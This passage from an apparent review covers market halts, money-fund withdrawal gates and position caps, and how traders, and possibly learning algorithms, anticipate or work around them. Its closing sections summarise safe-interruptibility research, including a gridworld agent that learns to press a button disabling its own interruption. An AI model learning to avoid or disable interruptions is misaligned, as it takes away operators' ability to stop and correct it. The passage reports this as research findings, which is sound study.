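In the model, a halt stops both markets, so traders have to move to the satellite beforehand, though later papers often describe them as moving once the main market has stopped. The seller with two lots of shares shows why they might move early. Selling one lot now and one later costs her 0.20 plus 0.90 times the chance of a halt. With a satellite, she can instead sell both lots now, losing 0.10 on the main market and 0.15 on the satellite, where there are fewer buyers. That costs 0.25 whether or not a halt follows, which is cheaper than waiting once the chance of a halt passes about 6%. Without the satellite,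 the threshold was 22%.

Traders may move to other markets before a halt, or during a halt that stops only the main market. Most of the evidence concerns moves during a halt.

### Two-minute interruptions in Frankfurt

When the price of a large German share moves too far on Xetra, Deutsche Börse's electronic market, continuous trading stops for an auction lasting two minutes plus a random period of up to 30 seconds. Three rival venues, Chi-X, Bats and Turquoise, keep trading the share and reject only individual orders priced far from the market. *Coordination of Circuit Breakers?*, by Clapham, Gomber and Panz, covers 2,337 of these interruptions between January 2011 and September 2015, all in shares from the DAX, an index of 30 large German companies.

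| Average per interruption | 15 minutes before | During |
|---|---|---|
| Xetra turnover per minute | €0.63 million | €0.22 million |
| Rival venues' turnover per minute | €0.32 million | €0.04 million |
| Rival venues' trades per minute | 51 | 8 |
| Rival venues' gap between best bid and offer | 0.10% | 0.41% |
| Xetra's share of turnover | 66% | 79% |

During the interruption on Xetra, turnover on rival venues fell by 86% and volatility there fell by 36%, so neither trading nor volatility spilled over. Xetra's share of turnover rose only because its own turnover fell less. Most trading stopped, then resumed on every venue when the interruption ended.

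The same data provide a test of the first claim. Xetra's share of turnover was 66% over the 15 minutes before an interruption and 67% over the last five, so traders did not move to rival venues as the threshold approached. The test is weak because Xetra keeps its thresholds secret and a two-minute auction gives sellers little reason to leave.

Clapham and colleagues left out interruptions that came too close together to measure separately. They found that on days when Xetra interrupted more DAX shares, trading shifted less toward Xetra and its rivals kept more of it, which suggests that traders behave differently in a wider crisis.

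### The hidden circuit breaker

*Market impacts of circuit breakers* (Guillaumie, Loiacono and colleagues, 2020), a study for the EU's markets regulator, ESMA, covers 20 venues between April and December 2016. When a share's main market halted, the gap between bids and offers on satellite markets widened from 0.40% to 1.10%, and volatility there fell by 70%. Traders cancelled more than two orders for every new one they sent. The satellite markets stayed open but hardly anyone traded on them, which Guillaumie and colleagues call a "hidden" circuit breaker.

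They also measured how much the open satellites helped find the right price. They took the part of each price change that the trend before the halt didn't predict, and calculated how much of it appeared during the halt. The share was 23% on the halted market and 24% on the satellites, so continuous trading on the satellites added almost nothing beyond the main market's auction.

When a satellite halted instead, traders did move to the main market. New orders there rose by 28% during the halt and fell by half when the satellite reopened. The main market's gap between bids and offers didn't change, so the market absorbed the extra orders easily.

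This study also excluded halts that came within ten minutes of another halt in the same share. On 24 June 2016, the day after the UK voted to leave the EU, 658 of the 1,250 halts in the sample were of that kind. The hidden circuit breaker is therefore well established for isolated interruptions but much less so for a crash.

### Why dealers leave with the main price

Dealers on a satellite market set their prices by watching the main one. Suppose a share last traded at €25.00. With the main market open, a dealer knows that the share is now worth either 5 cents more or 5 cents less, but not which. A quarter of the customers know which, and they sell only when the share is worth less. The others sell either way, so when someone sells, the chance that the share is worth less is four in seven. To break even, the dealer has to bid slightly below €25.00 and, by the same reasoning, offer slightly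 above it, which leaves a gap of 0.06% of the price.

Now the main market halts, and the auction could produce a price 50 cents higher or lower. With the same customers, the dealer has to bid €24.93 and offer €25.07, a gap of 0.57%. Trading costs ten times as much because the uncertainty is ten times as large.

The dealer also loses the place where it would normally sell what it buys. Many high-frequency firms buy on one venue and sell on another moments later, which they can't do while the main market is holding an auction. Clapham and colleagues found that trading shifted further toward Xetra in shares where traders sent more orders for each trade, a rough sign of high-frequency activity. The shift was also larger in shares whose trading was normally spread more evenly across venues. If the rival venues were real substitutes for Xetra, those shares in particular should have kept trading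 on them.

At the gaps in the ESMA study, selling €10,000 of shares on the satellite costs an investor about €55 during the halt, compared with €20 before it. If she waits a few minutes, she can sell in the auction, where everyone trades at a single price.

### Do halts disturb other shares?

When trading in a share is halted, traders who can't sell it may sell a similar share instead, and those who have lost money on it may need to sell other shares to raise cash. Either response would spread the disturbance to shares that are still trading, as seems to have happened between China's A-shares and B-shares in 2016.

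Brugler, Linton and colleagues (2018), in *The cross-sectional spillovers of single stock circuit breakers*, studied how a halt in one share affects trading in others, using London Stock Exchange data from July and August 2011. They compared 169 halts with 135 near-halts, when a share came within one percentage point of its threshold but didn't cross it in the next 15 minutes. They matched each halt with the five near-halts closest to it in date and time of day, then averaged trading across the roughly 600 other shares. By definition, the price of a near-halt share turns back or stalls, but the definition doesn't restrict how the other shares move.

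The other shares were less volatile after a halt than after a near-halt, by about half a standard deviation, and the gap between bids and offers was slightly narrower. Trading volume did not change significantly, so sellers did not visibly move to other shares. The volatility difference is only just statistically significant, and a difference about 40% as large already existed in the 15 minutes before the events. That earlier difference could be chance, but it makes the effect of the halts less certain.

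In *Intraday Rallies and Crashes*, Cui and Gozluklu (2016) reached the opposite conclusion from 54 halts in US shares between June 2010 and March 2013. They looked only at linked shares, those that arbitrageurs, who bet on the relationship between prices, would probably trade together with the halted one. These shares either had returns that moved closely with the halted share's after allowing for market-wide patterns, or had followed a similar price path over the previous year. They compared each linked share's trading during the halt with its normal level at that time of day, then subtracted the same change for an unlinked share of similar price and size. Volume and volatility were each about 14% higher in the linked shares. The gap between bids and offers did not change significantly overall.

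Linked shares differ from unlinked ones partly because the same news or trading strategy moves both them and the halted share, so Cui and Gozluklu's figure includes the effect of whatever caused the halt. Volume in the linked shares had already risen by more than half just before trading stopped. The London comparison comes closer to isolating the effect of the halt itself, because a near-halt also follows a large price move.

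But an average over 600 shares can hide a strong effect on a few. Cui and Gozluklu studied about 14 linked shares for each halt. If each of 14 shares became 14% more volatile, the average over 600 would rise by only about 0.3%. So a halt could make the few shares that arbitrageurs trade alongside the halted one more volatile while the rest of the market stays calm. Guillaumie and colleagues also saw some extra trading in closely related shares during European halts. None of this evidence covers a market-wide crash, and Brugler and colleagues warn that their result might not hold in one.

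### When only New York stopped

The NYSE opens each share with an auction, and delays the opening when buy and sell orders are badly out of balance. Other venues can trade the share during the delay. Chakrabarty, Corwin and Panayides (2011) studied these delays in *When a halt is not a halt*. According to Clapham and colleagues, they found that trading elsewhere rose significantly and helped to establish the right price, but that trading costs and volatility there were much higher. The shift in trading is consistent with the two-market theory.

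On 8 July 2015, a technical fault stopped all trading on the NYSE from 11:32 a.m. to 3:10 p.m. The SEC's *Corporate Stock Trading Volume, Spreads and Depth* (2016) reports that total trading in NYSE-listed company shares stayed well within its normal range for that year, because other venues, especially other exchanges, had unusually large increases in volume. The stoppage was unrelated to the value of any share, and traders could still see prices because several other exchanges were trading the same shares.

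### One index, two sets of rules

S&P 500 futures and funds that hold the index's shares carry almost the same risk but follow different rules overnight. In March 2020, the futures could not trade more than 5% from their reference price outside normal hours. The market-wide halts at 7% and 13% apply only during the normal session, according to the NYSE's *MWCB FAQ*, so SPY, the largest S&P 500 fund, could keep falling after the futures reached their limit.

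Optiver's *Market-wide circuit breakers* describes three occasions that month when the futures were stuck at their lower limit while SPY kept trading at lower prices. At times the two differed by more than 2%. If the index had closed at 100, the futures would have stood at 95 while SPY implied a value below 93. Few people will pay 95 for something they can buy for 93, so anyone who held only futures would have struggled to sell them. Each time the limit lifted at the start of the normal session, the futures dropped to the level SPY had implied, so the limit had only delayed their fall.

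Optiver reports that SPY's share of combined trading in SPY and the futures rose from an average of 4% to 20%. That rise alone doesn't show that trading moved to SPY, because total trading also fell, and Optiver gives conflicting figures for how much. If the total fell by half, according to one passage, the dollar amount of SPY trading rose to two and a half times its average. If it fell by nearly 90%, according to another, SPY trading fell by about half. Optiver also says that many traders had to sit out because they could trade only the futures.

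Optiver, a trading firm that uses these futures to hedge, was arguing for rules that would reopen them sooner, so its claims about harm to investors call for caution. The price gap is firmer evidence because anyone with the trading records can check it. The new overnight share sessions, with their 20% bands, could create more such gaps whenever index futures reach a tighter limit.

### Oil at the weekend

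Oil futures close for 49 hours every weekend. The United States and Israel began air strikes on Iran on Saturday 28 February 2026, when every commodity exchange was shut, according to the crypto company Arrakis (2026). Oil kept trading on Hyperliquid through perpetual futures, which never expire. Hyperliquid is a round-the-clock exchange that runs on its own blockchain, a ledger shared among many computers.

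Devens found in *Hyperliquid*, a crypto research firm's report, that the contract on US crude started moving at 06:14 UTC, before officials confirmed the strikes. Shortly before the main futures reopened, the contract's price had risen by about 44% of the $7.72 that the futures eventually jumped. On a second weekend of major news, trading grew from $14 million to $305.6 million and the gap between bids and offers stayed near 0.04%, so liquidity held up, unlike on the European satellite markets.

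Hyperliquid also had its own limit, which stopped its contract from rising more than 5% over a weekend. On that second weekend the contract stuck at the ceiling of $95.80, and the main futures then reopened at $106. The ceiling implies a starting price of about $91.20, so the limit allowed about $4.60 of a rise of nearly $15. Traders who turned to Hyperliquid because the main market was closed could still run into a price limit there.

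Over a longer period, the contract was a good guide to the main market. Across the 30 weekend closures in Armani's *Hyperliquid priced WTI while futures were shut* (2026), the contract's weekend move explained about three quarters of where the futures reopened. It also moved in the right direction every time oil moved more than one percentage point. Armani works for a crypto data company, but the reopening prices are easy to check. *Derivatives get smaller, shorter and always on* (2026), from FIA, the futures industry's trade association, also notes that the contracts stayed available while the main markets were closed.

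This is strong evidence that a satellite market can find a price on its own, but weaker evidence that trading moved there from the main market. Even $305.6 million is tiny next to the tens of billions of dollars' worth of the main oil futures that trade on an ordinary weekday. Many Hyperliquid traders may also never have held an oil future on a traditional exchange.

### When waiting costs more than moving

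Much of the difference between these cases comes from how long trading stops. If a share's price has a standard deviation of 2% over a day, the standard deviation is about 0.2% over a four-minute halt and about 1.5% over the 3 hours and 38 minutes of the NYSE fault. Selling on a satellite during a European halt costs about 0.55%, half the gap between bids and offers. Few investors would pay that to avoid four minutes of risk, but many would pay it to avoid an afternoon of risk. Prices move more than usual around a halt, which makes waiting riskier, but investors who wait can trade in the auction at the end and avoid the satellite's wide gap.

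Traders also need a price they trust. In July 2015 they could get one from the other US exchanges. In Frankfurt they treated Xetra's price as the real one, so there was little trading on rival markets while Xetra was paused. Clapham and colleagues conclude that European halts don't need formal coordination as long as traders agree on one main market. They warn that this could change if trading spreads out further, and Xetra's share of DAX trading fell from 69% to 61.5% over their study. But their results don't show coordination becoming more necessary, because trading moved most strongly toward Xetra in the shares whose trading was most spread out.

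Subrahmanyam's theory fits long closures better than short ones, because it assumes traders can't postpone their trades. His prediction that traders move from the larger market to the smaller one before a halt that stops both has had little direct testing. The US market-wide halts would be a good test, since they stop every exchange at once and everyone knows the thresholds. If he is right, the smaller exchanges' share of trading should have risen as the S&P 500 neared a 7% fall in March 2020.

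## Do people run ahead of withdrawal gates and work around caps and rate limits?

An investor who fears a stock market halt can sometimes sell on another venue, but an investor in a money market fund can get her cash only from the fund. If she fears that the fund will suspend withdrawals, she has to leave before it does. Withdrawal gates are also easier to study than market-wide halts, because on any one day many funds are at different distances from the same threshold while their investors read the same news.

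### The 30% rule

The SEC's 2014 gate rule took effect in October 2016. It covered prime funds, which lend to companies and banks for short periods, and funds that hold state and local debt. Each fund had to publish daily the share of its holdings in weekly liquid assets, which are cash, some kinds of government debt, and anything due to turn into cash within a week. Once that share fell below 30%, the board could suspend withdrawals, charge a fee of up to 2% on them, or both. Below 10%, the fund had to charge a 1% fee unless its board decided that a fee would not serve investors.

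A fund usually pays departing investors out of its liquid assets, so withdrawals move it toward the 30% threshold. A $10 billion fund with 42% in liquid assets reaches the threshold after paying out about $1.7 billion, and one that starts at 35% reaches it after about $0.7 billion. Anyone could calculate this from the published figures.

The SEC's chair, Mary Jo White, expected gates and fees to reduce the risk of runs. Commissioner Kara Stein argued that investors would rush to redeem as a gate became more likely, and that a run on one fund could spread to others. Two of the five commissioners voted against the rule.

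### How a possible gate can start a run

Three months before the vote, *Gates, Fees, and Preemptive Runs* (Cipriani, Martin and colleagues, 2014) presented a model in which a gate causes a run that would not otherwise happen. In a version with round numbers, a hundred investors each put $100 into a fund. Twenty will need their cash this week, 40 next week and 40 the week after, but the last 80 don't yet know which of the two later weeks they will need it. The fund keeps $6,000 in cash and puts $4,000 into loans that mature in the third week. If it sells the loans early, it gets only half of what it paid.

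This week, 40% of the investors hear that the loans may be in trouble. Next week they will learn the truth. There is a 60% chance that every $100 of loans pays $110 and a 40% chance that it pays $80.

Without a gate, an informed investor stays, because waiting is worth $103 on average. If the news turns out to be bad, she takes out her $100 next week. If it is good, she takes out $100 next week if she needs the cash then, or gets $110 if she can wait longer.

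Now suppose the fund stops withdrawals when its cash runs out. If the news is bad, 56 people ask for their money next week: the 40 who need it and 16 informed investors who don't. After this week's payments, the fund can pay only 40 of them. The others have to wait another week and get $80, which may be worth only $40 to someone who needed the money sooner. Waiting is now worth about $98 on average, so she leaves this week with $100, and so do the other 31 informed investors who don't yet need their cash. The fund then has $800 left for the 24 remaining investors who will need a total of $2,400 next week, so it hits its gate even if the loans are sound.

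In the earlier tipping-point example, sellers rushed only if they expected enough others to. These investors leave early even if they expect nobody else to, because they have bad news and know a gate could trap them.

Cipriani and colleagues also show that a fund can't always solve this by promising to keep the gate open. If the news is bad, the fund would have to sell $3,200 of loans to raise the $1,600 needed to pay the 16 extra people next week. The remaining loans would pay $640, or about $27 for each of the 24 investors who stayed. With a gate, everyone still in the fund gets $80. A board that cares about its investors would therefore close the gate, and informed investors know this.

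The half-price sale gives the board a clear reason to close the gate, but Cipriani and colleagues note that money market funds have historically lost only a few percent. Losses that small give a board much less reason to close a gate unless a large share of investors is leaving. The case for a small fee is stronger, because in the model a fund that cares equally about all its investors always prefers a small fee to no fee once the bad news is out. But a fee of any size can also start an early run if the news is bad enough.

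The fund industry's trade group, ICI, replied to the New York Fed's blog post on the model. Its *"Preemptive Runs" and Money Market Fund Gates and Fees* called the theoretical insight interesting but doubted that it would hold in practice.

### March 2020

The start of the pandemic tested the rule. In the two weeks from 9 March 2020, institutional investors, such as companies with payroll money to invest, withdrew $96 billion from the prime funds that serve them, about 30% of the funds' assets.

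Li, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Liquidity Restrictions, Runs, and Central Bank Interventions*, compared each fund's daily flows with the liquid share it had published two days earlier. In the month before the run, the two were unrelated. During the run, a fund whose liquid share was 6.5 percentage points lower lost an extra 0.9% of its assets a day, about a third of the average daily outflow. The relationship was about a third stronger for funds with liquid shares below 40%, which were closer to the threshold, than for funds above 50%.

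Investors might have avoided illiquid funds even if gates had not been possible. Li and colleagues tested this in two ways. First, they looked at daily liquid assets, which funds also had to publish. This is the share of assets a fund could turn into cash overnight, so it should have mattered even more to investors who wanted their money immediately. No gate depended on it, and it did not predict outflows. Second, they looked at the run of September 2008, when prime funds lost a similar share of their assets and no gate rule existed. The link between liquidity and outflows was about one-seventh as strong then, and it didn't strengthen at low levels of liquidity.

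The daily-liquidity test is the better of the two. In 2008, funds didn't have to publish their liquidity every day, so investors may have ignored it because they couldn't see it.

Withdrawals also use up liquid assets, so a low liquid share could be a result of a run as well as a cause. *Sophisticated and Unsophisticated Runs* (Cipriani and La Spada, 2020) therefore uses each fund's average liquidity in late 2019. A fund that was 10 percentage points less liquid during that period lost an extra 1.1% of its assets a day during the run. The paper also finds that, among dollar funds based outside the US, those exempt from gates and fees lost 1.3 percentage points less a day than the others, which had similar investors. But the exempt funds had to price their shares at market value, while the others could hold theirs at a constant price. An investor who leaves a constant-price fund early may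 escape losses that fall on those who stay, so pricing may explain some of the gap.

A threshold can only set off a rush to withdraw among investors who watch it. The same gate rule applied to funds for individuals, but those closer to the 30% threshold did not have larger withdrawals. Individuals tended to leave when institutions were leaving other funds run by the same company.

Institutions did watch the 30% threshold, and they may have feared it more than they needed to. Only one fund, run by Northern, fell below it. That fund imposed neither a gate nor a fee, but investors kept withdrawing and it closed that summer. The ICI, which had doubted the theory in 2014, later reported that many institutional investors thought a fund below the threshold had to impose a gate or fee, when the decision was up to its board. It concluded that the threshold had added to the stress on prime funds.

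### How much of the run did the gate cause?

*Investor size, liquidity and prime money market fund stress* (Bank for International Settlements, 2021) disputes part of this account. It uses a fund's minimum investment as a rough guide to the size of its investors. Daily outflows were 1.7 percentage points higher from funds with large investors than from funds with small ones. Among the large-investor funds, daily outflows from the less liquid half were only 0.3 points higher than from the more liquid half, a gap that could be due to chance. Among the small-investor funds, the gap was 0.8 points. The paper suggests that large investors needed cash for their own reasons and withdrew it from wherever they had it.

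The two findings conflict less than they seem to, because the later study sorted funds into halves by their average liquidity in January and February. It therefore treated all the funds in the lower half alike, however close they came to 30% in March. This avoids confusing cause and effect, but it makes a reaction to the threshold harder to detect. The 2008 run also supports the view that gates were not the main cause, since investors then withdrew about 30% in two weeks without any gate to fear. But that run followed the failure of the bank Lehman Brothers, and there was no comparable worry about credit in March 2020. Most likely, companies would have withdrawn a lot of cash even without the rule, and the rule made them leave the funds nearest the threshold faster.

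The rule probably affected fund managers too. Funds hold liquid reserves for emergencies, but spending them brought a fund closer to the 30% threshold. Early in the run, the managers who faced the largest withdrawals raised their liquid share by selling less liquid assets when few people wanted to buy them. These sales may have worsened the cash shortage in the wider market.

European evidence also points to a limited effect. Dunne and Giuliana (2022), in *Did liquidity limits amplify money market fund redemptions during the COVID crisis?*, found that rules linking liquidity thresholds to gates and fees worsened outflows at the peak of the crisis. Liquidity and withdrawals were still linked afterwards, though more weakly, but the same link appeared in exempt funds, so the rules can't explain it.

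Cipriani and La Spada consider their results consistent with the SEC's reasons for abolishing the rule in 2023.

Charging investors who withdraw may work better than restricting withdrawals. *Financial fragility in open-ended mutual funds* (Dunne, Emter and colleagues, 2023) found that, among corporate bond funds based in Ireland, those that could charge departing investors had lower net outflows in March 2020 than those that could only restrict withdrawals. Funds choose their own tools, so the two groups may have differed in other ways. The result is still plausible, because a charge that covers the cost of each withdrawal removes much of the advantage of leaving first. A charge that starts only at a known threshold preserves that advantage for investors who withdraw before the threshold is reached.

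### A hedge fund changes exchanges

A gate blocks everyone in a fund at once, so each investor wants to withdraw before the others. An exposure cap limits one trader, who gains little by hurrying and more by holding the same position somewhere the cap doesn't apply.

In 2006 the hedge fund Amaranth worked around limits on its natural gas positions. *Excessive Speculation in the Natural Gas Market* (2007), a staff report from the US Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, reconstructs the case from millions of trades. Amaranth traded on two main exchanges. The New York Mercantile Exchange (NYMEX) allowed a trader no more than 1,000 contracts, after offsetting purchases against sales, in the last three days before a futures contract expired. At other times, a trader who held more than 12,000 contracts faced a review, and NYMEX could order cuts. The Intercontinental Exchange (ICE),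 an electronic rival, had no limits because a law passed in 2000 exempted it from most federal oversight.

NYMEX reviewed Amaranth almost every month that year and raised the level it would tolerate several times. By early August, Amaranth accounted for about half of all outstanding September futures on the exchange. It was short, so it would profit if the price fell. On 8 August, NYMEX told Amaranth to start cutting its September position.

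| Amaranth's short position in NYMEX futures | September contracts | October contracts | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 August | 53,979 | 47,995 | 101,974 |
| 8 August | 48,600 | 55,650 | 104,250 |
| 9 August | 24,290 | 73,210 | 97,500 |
| 10 August | 24,277 | 63,994 | 88,271 |

Amaranth halved its September position in two days, mostly by moving into October. Its compliance officer told NYMEX that the firm had understood the concern to be only about the expiring month. NYMEX then told it to cut October as well. Amaranth complied while building up matching positions on ICE over the same days. By 29 August it was short about 105,000 September contracts and 90,000 October contracts across the two exchanges. A one-cent price change on 100,000 contracts means a gain or loss of $10 million.

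The cap worked on Nymex but had no effect on Amaranth's total bet, because the fund moved positions to ICE. The timing strongly suggests that Amaranth moved because of Nymex's order. Its lead gas trader, Brian Hunter, had already praised ICE in an April message because "there are no expiration limits like Nymex clearing". From late August to mid-September, Amaranth's gas positions lost more than $2 billion, and the $8 billion fund had to sell everything.

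Traders gave up very little by moving from NYMEX to ICE. NYMEX never stopped trading, so dealers on ICE could still see its prices, and volume on ICE was often as large as on NYMEX. This made ICE a much better substitute than the rival venues in Frankfurt were during a pause on Xetra.

The Senate staff recommended that the federal regulator, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), monitor each trader's combined position on both exchanges. NYMEX had already tried a smaller fix in February 2007, when it required anyone seeking an exemption from its expiry limit to disclose large positions held elsewhere. In the first few months, only two applicants reported any. The staff warned that such a requirement might shift more trading to venues without one.

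### Adding up accounts

The NYMEX rule limited what a person could "own or control", so traders couldn't get around the cap by opening more accounts. A trader who runs accounts for three clients, each holding 900 contracts, controls 2,700 contracts and is over the limit even though none of the clients is.

The CFTC's rules for federal position limits similarly add together accounts in which the same person controls the trading or owns at least 10%, and they treat people who trade under an agreement as one trader. Firms that share an owner but make their trading decisions separately can get an exemption, because otherwise two desks could jointly break a limit without knowing about each other's trades.

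Rules that add up related accounts depend on knowing who is behind each one. Regulators can look up owners and managers, but an unwritten agreement is harder to prove, and some groups don't need an agreement. The large investors in Shenzhen who pushed shares to their upper limit could act together just by watching the price, and no rule about common control would have counted them as one trader. Adding up accounts also requires access to the records. NYMEX could combine all of Amaranth's positions on its own exchange but had no routine access to those on ICE.

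### Charging for orders

Some exchanges limit the rate of orders by charging firms that send many orders per trade. The Italian stock exchange introduced such a charge in April 2012 because the market regulator worried that fast traders were placing and cancelling orders to mislead others, and had asked for it. A firm paid one cent for each order beyond 100 per trade, two cents beyond 500 and two and a half cents beyond 1,000, up to €1,000 a day. A firm that made 200 trades and sent 50,000 orders would pay for 30,000 of them, or €300. The exchange calculated the ratio daily, so a firm couldn't offset a busy day with a quiet one. It also counted all of a firm's orders together, so the firm couldn't avoid the charge by spreading them across shares.

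Before the fee on high order-to-trade ratios, only seven of perhaps 90 member firms averaged more than 100 orders per trade, and one of them averaged 1,947 (Friederich and Payne, 2015, *Order-to-trade ratios and market liquidity*). Afterwards, the average ratio fell to 10 or less, and the fee raised almost no money. The fee was at most €1,000 a day, which is little for a trading firm, so Friederich and Payne suspect that firms changed because they feared tougher rules if they didn't.

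The charge therefore worked as intended, but it also made the market less liquid. Friederich and Payne compared 51 Italian shares with 51 similar shares from other eurozone countries over the two months before and after the change. The gap between the best bid and offer didn't widen relative to the comparison group, but the amount available at those two prices fell by about 20%, and at the best five price levels on each side by about 30%. The price moved about 45% further after a typical trade, which suggests that the missing orders had been real offers to trade, not just bluffs.

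Dealers who stand ready to buy and sell have to send many orders. A dealer who keeps one bid and one offer in each of 50 shares, and revises them all every ten seconds as prices change, sends 36,000 orders an hour and needs 360 trades an hour to avoid the fee. The easiest way to send fewer orders is to stop placing those unlikely to trade, such as bids well below the current price, but these bids slow a sudden fall.

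Dealers could have moved to venues where the fee didn't apply, but liquidity fell almost as much when Friederich and Payne counted all venues together. Most of the lost liquidity therefore disappeared instead of moving. Milan still handled more than 80% of trading in Italian shares, so a dealer elsewhere may have had too few customers.

Later work makes the Italian result look less general. Aggarwal, Panchapagesan and Thomas report in *When is the Order to Trade fee effective?* that Capelle-Blancard (2017) studied the same fee over a longer period and found no significant effect on liquidity or volatility. Jørgensen, Skjeltorp and Ødegaard found in *Throttling hyperactive robots* that a fee on the Oslo exchange lowered order-to-trade ratios and left liquidity largely unchanged. They attribute this to the fee's design, which encouraged traders to keep supplying liquidity.

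Aggarwal and colleagues studied two fees on share futures and options at India's National Stock Exchange. The exchange introduced the first because its computers were overloaded, and the fee applied to every order from every trader. The ratio of orders to trades fell and liquidity improved, but some of the heavy ordering moved to the market for the shares themselves, which had no fee. The regulator introduced the second fee because of public concern about algorithms. It covered only algorithmic orders more than 1% away from the last price, and dealers with market-making duties were exempt. Traders placed a smaller share of their orders outside the 1% line, but the overall ratio did not fall.

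The first Indian fee and the Italian fee had opposite effects on liquidity, probably because they restrained different traders. In India, a mixed group that included informal fund managers and small investors made most of the cuts in order-to-trade ratios. Firms trading with their own money, many of which acted as dealers, kept their ratios about the same and lost less to faster traders. In Italy, the fee fell on a handful of high-speed firms, and the loss of standing orders suggests they had been supplying much of the market's liquidity.

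## Would a learning algorithm learn to anticipate or exploit a safeguard?

Amaranth's traders knew that ICE had no position limits, and the trading firms in Milan could read the fee schedule. But a reinforcement-learning program may have only a record of its actions and earnings. Whether it adapts to a safeguard depends on how the safeguard shows up in that record.

### How a reinforcement learner values an action

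The program estimates the total reward that will follow each action in each situation it meets. After acting, it moves the estimate part of the way toward the actual result. If it expected 4, earned 10 and moves a tenth of the way, the new estimate is 4.6. It usually picks the action with the highest estimate, but sometimes tries another at random in case an estimate is wrong.

Rewards often arrive several steps after the action that led to them. The program therefore adds the reward it has just received to its estimate for the situation it has now reached:

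new estimate = old estimate + *α* × (reward + value of the next situation − old estimate)

Here *α* is the fraction of the way it moves, a tenth in the example. Two standard algorithms, Q-learning and Sarsa, differ only in the "value of the next situation". Q-learning uses the estimate for the best action available there, while Sarsa (short for "state, action, reward, state, action") uses the estimate for the action the program took there. The two usually agree, because a program usually takes the action with the highest estimate, but they disagree when something forces it to take a different one.

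### Two paths and a room

Suppose a program chooses between two paths. Path B always gives a reward of 6. Path A leads to a room where the program can choose "go" for a reward of 10 or "stop" for a reward of 0. Without intervention, both algorithms learn to take path A and then choose "go".

Now an operator watches the room and forces the program to stop half the time. The program records each visit as either stopping and earning 0 or going and earning 10. Its estimate for "go" stays at 10, because going still earns 10. Q-learning values the room by its best action, so it rates path A at 10 and keeps choosing it. Sarsa values the room by the average of what the program did there, which is 5, so it rates path A below path B and learns to avoid the room.

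Now suppose there is no operator, but "go" itself earns nothing half the time. The record then contains rewards of 10 for some "go" visits and 0 for others. Both algorithms value "go" and path A at 5 each, and take path B.

| What happens in the room | Q-learning's value for path A | Sarsa's value for path A | Path B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing interferes | 10 | 10 | 6 |
| An operator forces "stop" half the time | 10 | 5 | 6 |
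| "Go" fails half the time | 5 | 5 | 6 |

In both of the last two cases, a program that takes path A earns 5 on average. The Q-learner under the operator would be better off on path B and never finds out, which is what the operator wants, since the operator can keep intervening without teaching the program to stay away. (These values ignore the occasional random action.)

The result depends on how the software logs the interruption. If it logs the operator's intervention as "the program chose go and earned 0", the second case becomes the third, and Q-learning avoids the room as well.

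### Market halts belong to the environment

A trading halt is like the unreliable "go". A program that sends a sell order during a halt has chosen to sell, but the order doesn't execute, and the price may be much lower when trading resumes. Q-learning and Sarsa both count those losses against whatever led the program to be holding shares at that moment. The program in the first section would learn to sell at $94 with either algorithm, because a halt at $93 could keep it from selling until the price was $89.

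Withdrawal gates work the same way, as do rate limits and position caps that reject orders. A trader's own firm can create the other kind of pause, for instance when a risk manager takes control of an algorithm and closes its positions.

A program can learn to anticipate halts without live experiments, because recorded prices include past halts and show how much sellers lost when they were trapped. Market-wide halts are too rare for it to learn much from, but pauses in single US stocks happen thousands of times a year. If learning algorithms adapt to any halts, they will probably adapt to those first, although the evidence from human traders suggests that short pauses give them little reason to rush to trade beforehand.

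### Many copies of the same seller

A program that trains alone in a simulator learns to sell at $94 and gets $94. Suppose many funds run similar programs. If they all sell at once, they push the price through $93 and trigger the halt. If half of their orders execute before the halt at an average of $93.50, and the rest execute at $89 after the reopening, each program gets $91.25 on average.

| | Others wait | Others sell |
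|---|---|---|
| This program sells | $94.00 | $91.25 |
| This program waits | $93.00 | $89.00 |

Each program should learn to sell, because selling earns more whatever the others do. But each would have earned $93 if they had all waited. When they all sell, the halt happens on every such day instead of half of them. These effects would not appear in a simulator with only one learner.

### Safely interruptible agents

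In *Safely Interruptible Agents*, Orseau and Armstrong (2016) studied pauses imposed by a human operator. In one example, a warehouse robot can either sort boxes indoors or fetch boxes from outside, which is more valuable. When it rains, a person switches the robot off and carries it in. If it rains half the time, the robot may learn to stay indoors, even though nobody wanted to change its task.

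"Safely Interruptible Agents" models an interruption as a temporary change to the agent's behaviour rather than to its environment. An interruption scheme specifies the situations in which an operator may step in, how likely the operator is to do so, and what the agent does while interrupted. An agent is safely interruptible if, despite the interruptions, it still learns the behaviour that would be best if there were no further interruptions. Such an agent gains nothing by avoiding or seeking interruptions.

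Orseau and Armstrong proved that Q-learning is already safely interruptible. Sarsa isn't, but a small change makes it so: its update uses the action the agent would have taken without the operator, instead of the one the operator imposed. They also showed that an idealised agent, which no real computer could run, can be made safely interruptible in a very broad class of deterministic environments.

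The proof for Q-learning assumes that the environment has a finite number of situations, that the agent can get from any of them to any other, and that it keeps trying every action in every situation. It also requires that, if interruptions become almost certain over time, they do so slowly enough for the agent to keep learning what would have happened without them. The guarantee applies to what the agent eventually learns, not to every step along the way.

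A market halt violates the assumption about interruptions because it occurs every time the price reaches the trigger. In the two-path example, an operator who always forced "stop" would prevent the program from learning that "go" gives a reward of 10. An estimate for "go" that started at 0 would stay there, and Q-learning would avoid the room too. A halt also changes the price at which everyone trades next, so it can't count as a change in one agent's behaviour.

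The proof also doesn't cover many current systems. A neural network estimates the value of an unfamiliar situation from similar ones, and Q-learning with a neural network isn't guaranteed to settle on the right values. Other popular methods, such as proximal policy optimisation (PPO), learn from the program's own recent behaviour and so would tend to rate path A at 5, as Sarsa does. Leike and colleagues (2017) tested the difference in *AI Safety Gridworlds*, a set of tiny simulated worlds. In one, the agent might be stopped in a corridor on the way to its goal, but it could first make a detour to press a button that disabled the interruption. A learner that based its values on its own actual behaviour learned to press the button, while one that used Q-learning walked down the corridor.

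A trading firm might not want a program that ignored halts, even if it could build one, because an investor would rather have a program that avoids being trapped with a large position. Orseau and Armstrong raise a similar point about interruptions that the agent knows of in advance, such as a nightly shutdown. The operator wants the agent to accept these interruptions and also prepare for them, a problem they left to later work. A halt with a published trigger falls between a scheduled interruption and an unexpected one, because traders know what will trigger it but not when.

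### When one agent's interruption teaches another

El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017) extended safe interruptibility to groups of agents in *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*. An agent that nobody ever interrupts can still learn from interruptions to others.

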